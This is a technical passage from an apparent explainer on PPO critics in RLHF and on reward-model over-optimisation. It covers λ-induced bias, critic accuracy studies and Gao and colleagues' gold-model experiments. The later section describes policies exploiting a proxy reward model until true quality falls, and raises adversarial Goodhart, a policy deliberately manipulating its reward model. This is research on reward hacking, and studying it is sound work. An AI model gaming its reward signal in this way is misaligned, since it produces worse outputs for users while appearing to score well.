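The formula also implies that overrating every unfinished prefix by the same amount biases the policy towards longer responses, and underrating them has the opposite effect. Suppose the critic overrates each unfinished prefix by 0.1, with λ = 0.95. Ending the response now gets no bonus, because no unfinished prefixes follow. Continuing through 20 more of them gets a bonus of 0.1 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or 0.064, and continuing through 100 gets 0.099.

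Yuan and colleagues saw something like the pessimistic case when they initialized the critic from the reward model, which scored incomplete text too low. Responses shortened sharply at the start of PPO training. They attribute this to higher advantages for earlier tokens. That can't fully explain the shortening, because a bonus that depends only on a token's position is a function of the prefix and should cancel from the expected update. A likelier cause is that a longer response passes through more underrated prefixes.

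### A worse path that wins

Suppose the policy reaches a fork and chooses between two tokens with equal probability. One leads to path A, with a true reward of 0.5, and the other leads to path B, with a true reward of 0.6. The critic values the fork and path B correctly, but it overrates the first $n$ prefixes on path A after the fork by 0.4. The estimated return for path A is then $0.5 + 0.4\,(1-\lambda^n)$, while the estimate for path B is always 0.6.

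| Overrated prefixes in a row | Path A, λ = 0 | Path A, λ = 0.95 | Path A, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With λ = 0.95, a single overrated prefix does little harm, and path B still ranks higher. Six in a row are enough to reverse the order, and a hundred do nearly as much harm as setting λ = 0 would. Such runs matter because a critic's errors are unlikely to be independent from one token to the next. If a confident tone or a familiar opening distorts the critic's estimate at one token, it will probably still distort the estimate fifty tokens later.

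The update to the log-odds of path A is proportional to ½ × ½ × (estimate for A − estimate for B). The correct value is −0.025. With one overrated prefix, it is −0.020, which is slightly too weak but has the right sign. With a hundred overrated prefixes, it is +0.074, which is about three times as strong as it should be and has the wrong sign.

A λ slightly below 1 avoids most of this. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ ≈ 0.99989 on Reasoning Gym, a set of computer-generated reasoning puzzles. They chose that value so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep 40% of the final score. It gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, though with only two runs per setting. In the example above, path A would need about 2,600 overrated prefixes in a row to win at this λ. They note that earlier comparisons often missed the useful range because they tested λ = 1 against values of λ so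 low that the final score had almost no effect.

### How refitting limits the damage

The biased update makes the policy take path A more often, so it collects more responses from path A, each with a return of 0.5. If the critic trains on observed returns, these responses correct its predictions for path A, moving them from 0.9 towards 0.5.

But the correction takes time. Suppose each round of training removes 20% of the critic's error on the hundred overrated prefixes. The error falls from 0.4 to 0.32, then to 0.256, and path A keeps its lead until the error drops to about 0.1, so the first seven updates push the policy the wrong way. If the steps are small, the policy needs about twenty updates to get back to where it started, and it improves only after that.

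An equal error in the frozen reward model changes the goal of training, whereas the critic's error only misdirects the policy's updates. If the reward model gives path A 0.9 instead of 0.5, the critic is trained on a return of 0.9, and more training moves its estimate closer to that wrong value. Setting λ to 1 doesn't help, because the return itself is wrong. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and a reference model that takes each path half the time, the formula for the best policy gives path A a probability of 12% under the true rewards and 99.8% under the wrong ones.

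The shift toward path A can still have lasting effects. If the policy reaches 99% path A before the critic catches up, it samples path B only once in a hundred responses, so evidence for path B arrives slowly. Similarly, when λ is below 1, the policy learns from the start to avoid prefixes that the critic underrates, and the critic then sees few of the returns that would correct its predictions.

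### When the correction fails

Refitting works badly if the critic learns slowly. Suppose the true value of a prefix rises by 0.02 per round because the policy is improving, and each round the critic closes 20% of the gap between its prediction and the true value. Its prediction then settles about 0.1 below the true value while the policy keeps improving. If the policy improves faster on some paths than on others, the lag differs between them, and it is this difference that biases the choice of token. A critic may also be too small, or have too little data, to tell a good prefix from a bad one, and then the error never goes away. Continued training does not always help either. Wang and colleagues found that a PPO critic got slightly worse at predicting whether the value would rise or fall.

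Reusing samples causes two problems. During repeated passes over a batch, the policy changes but the returns still describe the older policy that generated the responses, so the critic learns outdated values. Repeated passes also let the critic memorise individual returns. If the algorithm then computes advantages for the same batch, the baseline depends on the tokens chosen and no longer cancels in expectation. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch so closely that every one-step error is zero and the policy gradient vanishes. They therefore updated the policy using the critic from before the refit and limited how much the critic could change in each round. Venkatraman and colleagues, whose baseline mixes the critic's prediction with the average score of the other responses, similarly set the mixing ratio using only earlier batches.

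Bootstrapped targets are the most serious problem because they train the critic partly on its own errors. The hundred overrated prefixes show the effect even if the critic fits its targets perfectly in every round. If the targets are observed returns, one round removes the whole error. If each target is the prediction for the next prefix (λ = 0), only the last prefix gets a correct target in the first round and only the last two in the second, so the correction takes a hundred rounds to reach the fork. With λ = 0.95, the error just after the fork is still 0.3975 after one round and takes seven rounds to fall below 0.1.

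Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ = 1 for the critic's targets only, an option that NVIDIA's library also offers. This lets the critic's errors shrink faster, though it doesn't remove the bias from the policy update. Schulman and colleagues had tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference, again probably because the robots earned rewards throughout the task.

### Overestimation in value-based control

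Researchers first studied these problems in Q-learning, a method with no separate policy network. Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Its training target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Taking the maximum turns random errors into systematic ones. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55. With ten such actions, it averages nearly 0.6. The target carries this excess back to earlier states, whose own targets then carry it further.

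*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that overestimation can arise from any source of error in the estimates. It also reports substantial overestimation in some Atari games for DQN, the best-known version of Q-learning with neural networks. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the evaluation in the example above averages 0.5, the true value. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, uses the current network and an older copy of it, so their errors aren't independent. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN only partly removes the bias.

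Overestimation can occur even without an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied algorithms in which a policy network adjusts its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. Their proof compares two policies reached by small steps from the same starting policy, the first by following the critic and the second by following the true values. The critic's estimate for the first policy is at least as high as for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy, it must overestimate the first or, at best, estimate it correctly. They then measured the critic's error in two simulated walking tasks and found clear overestimation in both.

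In another experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the critic's errors from the policy's response to them. They trained critics whose targets changed at different speeds. With a fixed policy, all the critics converged to similar values. When the policy also learned from the critic, the fast-changing targets made the values diverge. They describe a feedback loop in which an inaccurate critic makes the policy worse, and a poor policy makes the critic overestimate more.

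The TD3 algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target, on the grounds that the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. It also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates. Using a single estimate instead of the lower of two cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on a task with a four-legged robot. On a task with a running robot, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so the harm from overestimation varies by task.

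PPO's critic in RLHF is less exposed to this loop. Its targets average over the tokens the policy sampled and contain no maximum, and they come from recent responses, while TD3 learns from data stored since the start of training. But a low λ makes PPO more like TD3. At λ = 0, the advantage of every token but the last is the predicted rise in value plus any KL penalty, so the policy follows the critic much as it does in TD3. If λ is 1 for both the advantages and the critic's targets, the critic never learns from its own predictions, and the loop can't start.

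### A condition for an unbiased critic

There is one known case in which an imperfect critic can replace the return entirely without biasing the policy gradient. Sutton and colleagues published the condition in 2000, and the linear critic in Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof rests on the same idea. It concerns a critic $f_w(s,y)$ that scores each possible next token, and it has two parts. The critic must be a weighted sum of the policy's own gradients,

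$$f_w(s,y) = w^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) ,$$

and the weights $w$ must minimise the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\pi(s,y) - f_w(s,y))^2\big]$ under the current policy. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q^\pi(s,y) - f_w(s,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\big] = 0 .$$

Equivalently, $f_w$ and the true $Q^\pi$ give the same policy gradient. The critic may still have large errors, but none of them lie in a direction in which the policy can move. In the Canberra example, the gradients for the two tokens are +0.3 and −0.7. With $w = 1$, the critic returns these numbers, which are the true advantages.

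PPO's critic doesn't meet this condition, because it takes only the prefix as input, not the next token, and it isn't a weighted sum of the policy's gradients. For a language model with 7 billion weights, a critic that met the condition would need 7 billion coefficients of its own, refitted to the optimum after each policy update. Schulman and colleagues add that the theory doesn't show how to use the order of events in time to get better estimates, which is what GAE is designed to do.

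The condition explains why the size of a critic's error is a poor guide to the harm it does. An error of 0.4 along both paths at the fork leaves the choice between them unchanged if the error covers equally long stretches of both, but the same error along path A alone can reverse the choice. Schulman and colleagues left open which measure of the critic's error best predicts the error in the policy gradient.

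## How accurate critics for language models are

Researchers can check a language model's critic directly by having the policy continue a prefix many times and comparing the critic's prediction with the average return. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate that approaches the prefix's true value $V$ as the number of continuations $K$ grows. If each response scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, which is at most 0.044 for 128 continuations. This check is harder to run in most other reinforcement learning environments because they can only restart from the beginning.

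Doubts about critics are older than their use in language models. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) compared a learned value network with near-exact values and with no baseline. The near-exact values made the policy gradient far less noisy than the learned network did. The network was still better than no baseline, but only slightly with about 2,000 samples.

In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models. They used PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K), with a reward for correct final answers. The critic barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain this, because they had searched extensively for good PPO settings.

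VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with Monte Carlo estimates and leaves the other settings alone. It estimates the value at the start of each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from there, and a step's advantage is the change in estimated value across it. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets, and it reached their best accuracy up to three times faster. But the extra sampling takes a lot of compute when responses are long. With 20 steps, eight continuations from each and continuations that average half a response, each training response requires generating about 80 responses' worth of extra text.

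### What an accurate critic would be worth

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success. Suppose a response has ten steps, the policy solves the prompt half the time, and the third step determines the outcome. The table shows which steps get credit or blame under different baselines.

| Baseline | Steps with a nonzero advantage | Sum of squared advantages |
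|---|---|---|
| Average score for the prompt | All ten | 2.5 |
| Exact critic, λ = 1 | The first three | 0.75 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0 | The third | 0.25 |
| Critic stuck at 0.5, λ = 0 | The tenth | 0.25 |

The first three rows give the same expected update with different amounts of noise. The last row has little noise, but the policy learns nothing on average, because the outcome no longer depends on what it writes in the tenth step. With λ = 1, the stuck critic would do exactly as well as the prompt average. So a critic has to follow changes in value within a response to improve on a group mean. When λ is low, failing to follow them harms training.

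### Critics that start from a reward model

The classic recipe starts the critic from the reward model, which makes accurate prediction harder because the reward model has learned to score only complete responses. When Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance tried this on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the critic initially predicted lower values for earlier tokens. They also identified a problem with using λ = 0.95 in the critic's training targets, because the final score then has almost no effect on the targets for early tokens in a long response.

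VC-PPO first trains the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions settle. It then keeps λ = 1 for the critic's targets, while the policy's advantages can still use λ = 0.95. Plain PPO scored 5.6 on AIME questions from the most recent two years, while VC-PPO scored 49.0. In the ablations, both changes appeared essential. Plain PPO's low score reflects a training collapse, though, so the gain is better evidence that VC-PPO avoids this collapse than that its critic is accurate.

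*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with seven changes to PPO. One of them, described in the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), adjusts λ to the length of the response. A longer response needs a λ closer to 1 for its early tokens to keep any of the final score. Using Qwen2.5-32B, Yue and colleagues claimed the best result at the time on AIME 2024, ahead of the critic-free methods GRPO and DAPO.

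A later test was less favourable to VAPO. Wang and colleagues ran a version with an adaptive λ, looser upward clipping and an extra loss on correct responses. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 32.0 across seven mathematics benchmarks, while their ordinary PPO averaged 34.6. On the 8B model, VAPO averaged 37.6 and PPO 37.5. Their PPO already used λ = 1 for both networks, so an adaptive λ had less room to improve it.

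### Flat predictions

A critic can still be inaccurate after these two faults are removed. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with λ = 1 and 20 batches of critic-only warm-up. They then made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. They found what they call value flattening, in which the estimates often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved, or sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

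As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. It was turning into something like a group mean. With λ below 1, such a critic would be worse than a group mean. If the prediction stays at $v$ throughout, every one-step error except the last is zero, and the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - v) .$$

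At λ = 0.95, only the last few dozen tokens would get much credit or blame, and in a response to a math problem, those tokens mostly state an answer the policy has already worked out.

Li and colleagues trace the flattening partly to the loss. When every token has the same target $R$, the squared error for one response splits into two terms:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2 .$$

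The second term penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. That can't be the whole explanation, because on fresh responses, predicting the true values still gives the lowest expected squared error. Suppose a prefix is worth 0.5 and the next step raises this to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.1, with equal probability. A critic that predicts all these values correctly has an average loss of 0.17 over the two positions, while one that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Memorisation may be the deciding factor. Once a critic has seen a response, it can fit that response best by predicting the response's final score at every token, so its predictions don't vary.

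Their other explanation is that neighbouring prefixes are almost identical, so the critic's gradients at these prefixes point in similar directions. Training at every token therefore repeats nearly the same update. They also tested FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. With the training settings unchanged, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

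SP³O trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. At the three main points, its critic's error in tracking changes within a response was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than PPO's. These figures cover only points where the critic was trained, so they don't show how much its predictions improved in between.

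The ablations support sparse training, but they give weaker support to the explanation that it helps by avoiding repeated updates. Training at eight points worked about as well as training at three, while using 16 or 64 lost most of the gain. But three randomly placed points gave an accuracy of 36.59, compared with 37.60 for ordinary PPO and 45.57 for the fixed points. Three random points in a response of several thousand tokens are usually hundreds of tokens apart, so they should also have avoided most of the repeated updates. Training near the end of the response also seems to matter, since removing the point at 95% lowered accuracy to 44.10 and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

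### Predicting the direction of change

Wang and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether a critic can tell if the value is rising or falling. For a PPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, they took 512 responses at each of five checkpoints and compared the critic's predictions at nine points in each response with the results of 128 continuations from each point. The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint, about the same as random guessing, and 45.91% of the time at the last, which is worse than guessing.

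Their alternative, TPPO, builds the change in value into the critic. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new token:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t,\, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t,\, R=0)} .$$

A token that is four times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8. TPPO's critic outputs one increment per token, adds up the increments so far and converts the sum into a probability, although its only training labels are the final outcomes.

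To isolate the effect of this modification, several critics were trained on the same frozen policy. An ordinary critic with the same loss predicted the direction of a change correctly 50.7% of the time, compared with 52.7% for TPPO's critic. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. The improvement looks real, but TPPO's critic is still only slightly better than chance.

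They also report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is weaker evidence of a more accurate critic than it seems, because with λ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, the sign of $R - V$ depends only on $R$ whenever $V$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The signs can therefore disagree only where a critic predicts a value outside that range, which TPPO's cannot do, or where all the continuations from a prefix had the same outcome. The second case was probably more common in the PPO run, since about half of its measured value changes were exactly zero by the end, compared with a third of TPPO's.

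The policies improved much more than the critics did. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the two studies used nearly the same seven.

| Study and model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
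| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

Ordinary PPO and GRPO finish within two points of each other in every row, as expected if the ordinary critic acts much like a group mean. Results differ more between the two studies. On the 8B model, ordinary PPO in the first study beat TPPO in the second, although the untrained model scored about the same in both. The studies used different training problems, and this or some other difference in set-up evidently mattered more than the critic. It is also unclear why a critic that predicts the direction of change only slightly better should help so much, since both studies set λ to 1, where the critic can only reduce noise, apart from the effect of clipping.

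### Larger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics are more accurate. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, tuning each size separately and repeating each run with ten random seeds. The errors were about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. Poor initialization and a changing policy don't explain this result, because the critics used both VC-PPO remedies and the policy was frozen.

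Shan and colleagues think the problem is that the critic predicts the value in a single pass. Results in complexity theory show that value functions can be as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and theorists widely believe that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve all such problems in one pass. More parameters wouldn't help, but writing out intermediate reasoning could. The argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the values of partial solutions to mathematics problems are that hard to compute. But size alone didn't help in the experiment, as the argument predicts.

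The generative critic writes its reasoning about a partial response and then gives an integer from 0 to 10, which is then converted into a probability. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. Without enough information about the policy, even GPT-5, which wrote the example reasoning for the critic's initial training, predicted values poorly. A strong model can find an error in a solution and still be unable to predict whether the policy is likely to recover from it.

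The generative critic had lower errors than ordinary critics and improved with size. In training runs on mathematics, methods using either kind of critic needed fewer samples than critic-free methods, and the generative critic outperformed the ordinary one later in training. However, it has to write text for every segment it evaluates, and generation already takes up most of the time in RLHF.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) instead used small critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. A critic based on Qwen3-0.6B-Base could guide a policy with 8 billion parameters, but the policy did worse than one with a full-sized critic. This is slightly at odds with the flat scaling curve that Shan and colleagues found with a frozen policy. Small critics may adapt more slowly to a changing policy, or be a poorer fit for the responses that larger models write.

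Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each critic a different half of the responses to every prompt. Two critics of 1.7 billion parameters then guided a 14-billion-parameter policy better than a full-sized critic did, with 20% less peak memory and about 20 seconds less per training step. Their full method, AsyPPO, beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with the 4B model and by about 3% with the 8B and 14B models. Part of the gain may come from changes to the policy's loss, such as ignoring the tokens where the two critics agree most. These results measure how well the trained policies performed, so they don't show how close the averaged predictions came to the true values.

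### Extra information and weak critics

Extra information also makes prediction easier. Venkatraman and colleagues tested their better-informed critics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the policy. On Reasoning Gym, the critic received the correct answer. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's inputs or outputs, it received three other responses to the same prompt and their scores. The ordinary critic beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt but did slightly worse than it on CodeIO. The better-informed critic beat both in each case, though each setting had only two or three runs.

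Giving the critic the solved Sudoku grid helped most, probably because a critic without it must solve much of the puzzle in one pass to tell whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. This fits Shan and colleagues' argument, since a reference solution provides the result of reasoning that the critic has no room to do.

Another option is to use the critic only when it predicts well. *EVPO* (2026) computes the critic's explained variance at each training step and switches to the batch mean when the explained variance is negative. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions leaves the advantages noisier than subtracting the mean would.

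*EVPO* reports better results than PPO and GRPO on four tasks in planning, interaction with an environment and mathematics. The method can only estimate explained variance from a finite batch, and it needs as much memory as PPO because it trains the critic even in steps that don't use it.

A positive explained variance doesn't rule out value flattening. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 for every token of a response has an explained variance of 0.64, yet it knows nothing about which tokens helped. The mixed baseline of Venkatraman and colleagues, called TETHER, sets a harder test:

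$$b_t = \rho\,V(s_t) + (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} .$$

It chooses ρ to predict returns as well as possible. The second term already reflects how hard the prompt is, so the critic's weight depends mainly on how much the critic improves the prediction beyond that.

### The dispute over critic-free training

Developers had practical reasons to drop the critic. It is usually as large as the policy and needs its own gradients and optimiser state, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. Judging by the measurements above, its predictions are often poor. A group mean needs no training. With RLOO's baseline and eight responses per prompt, the variance of the advantages is only about 14% higher than it would be with the prompt's exact value as the baseline.

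*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that critic-free methods dominate current practice. Liu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models, which use a variant of GRPO called GSPO. However, published methods may be a poor guide to what developers of the largest models use. Researchers at ByteDance worked on VAPO, at Alibaba on AsyPPO and at Mistral AI on Le Critique, so there is still interest in critics in industry.

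The case for restoring the critic gets stronger as responses get longer. In a response of 10,000 tokens, scoring against a group mean gives every token equal credit or blame, including thousands that made no difference. VinePPO can separate those from the tokens that mattered, but it needs more sampling as the number of steps grows. Groups also slow training, which has to wait for the slowest response in each group. A critic can work with just one response per prompt. With a single response, TPPO averaged 44.9 on the 8B model, only a point below its average with eight, while ordinary PPO averaged about 37.5 with either number.

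So far the evidence favours modified critics over ordinary ones more clearly than it favours critics over group means. Ordinary PPO roughly tied with GRPO in the two studies in the table, while Shan and colleagues found that ordinary critics learned from fewer samples. Modified critics beat GRPO, but mostly in papers by their inventors and on models of at most 14 billion parameters. The main exception in size is VAPO, which was tested on a model with 32 billion.

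### What is still unknown for human preferences

Nearly all these results come from tasks in which a program can check the answer. In RLHF with a learned reward model, the critic's task could be easier or harder. A false step in a proof can cut the chance of success from nearly 1 to nearly 0, whereas a chatbot's answer may gain or lose quality more gradually, through its tone, detail and length. A critic with fairly flat predictions would then be less wrong. But the critic also has to predict the KL penalties, which the experiments on value flattening and TPPO did not include.

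Initializing the critic from a reward model may do less harm in RLHF than in VC-PPO's experiments, where the critic initially output a reward model's scores but had to learn to predict a verifier's reward, which can be on a different scale. In RLHF, the critic's prediction for a complete response starts out about right. But the critic still starts with no training on incomplete text, so part of the problem remains. OpenAI's early systems worked with this initialization and λ = 0.95, but their summaries were only a few dozen tokens long.

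Some of these remedies don't apply directly to RLHF with a reward model. TPPO assumes that every response either succeeds or fails, while a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale. Open-ended questions have no reference solution to give the critic, although the other responses to the same prompt are still available. SP³O's sparse training would be the easiest to try because it needs neither binary outcomes nor a reference solution.

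Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking because they leave the expected objective unchanged. That holds for the policy gradient when λ is 1, but RLHF often uses a λ of 0.95. Researchers could measure the critic's errors in that setting without new human labels by sampling 128 continuations from each prefix, scoring them with the frozen reward model, and comparing their average score with the critic's prediction.

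## Over-optimisation of the reward model, and what the critic adds to it

Even a perfectly accurate critic only predicts the reward model's score, which may not match the response's quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far the two diverge during training. Their reinforcement learning runs used PPO, which trains a critic, so the critic may have caused some of the divergence they found.

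### The gold-model experiment

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because every stage of training needs new ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a frozen proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model, without using those scores to train it.

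They optimised the proxy score with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a response about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

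Larger proxies and more preference data both helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. So the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, at least across the two sizes tested.

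### The formula and its peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) .$$

The coefficients differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, trying several and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

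To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^* .$$

With the invented coefficients α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1.48, when $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
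| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat, but by $d = 20$ the policy has lost its entire gain. In the real fits, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly with proxy size. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak to $d \approx 20$ and doubles the maximum gold score to 3.0.

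A KL penalty raised the proxy score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions, and the researchers do not know why that limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

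### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues sort their results by a taxonomy of four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise. If $X$ is the gold reward, $Z$ the noise and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

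$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)} .$$

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the gold score rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of proxy score. This kind of noise slows the gold score's growth but never makes it fall, so it can't explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart mostly explains over-optimisation. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, where patterns in its training data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, but not at ten times the length. In causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart would require the policy to manipulate the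 proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from their models, and they warn that their curves may not hold for more capable ones.

The gold-model design doesn't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as the labellers, its scores can't show when a policy exploits those mistakes.

### A limit set by the preference data

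The original study found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. If a policy may move at most $K$ in KL divergence and the data contain $M$ comparisons, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

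$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The limit on the gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$ ($d$ in the earlier formula) up to a point. Beyond that, only more data can raise it, and only slowly. If σ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.17, and increasing the KL divergence above 8.7 does not raise this limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is 4.69, or 12% higher.

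Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, so these data barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The results for the larger proxies with noiseless labels favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ more clearly. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning.

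The bound levels off, but it doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The proof of its lower half suggests a possible explanation. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are equal, so raising the proxy score can't lower the gold score. The gold score can therefore fall only if the proxy predicts gold reward less accurately than the comparisons allow, for example by confidently giving high scores to unfamiliar text.

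The bound also covers PPO, within the assumptions of the model, because an ordinary critic brings in no further information about quality.

### The decline without a critic

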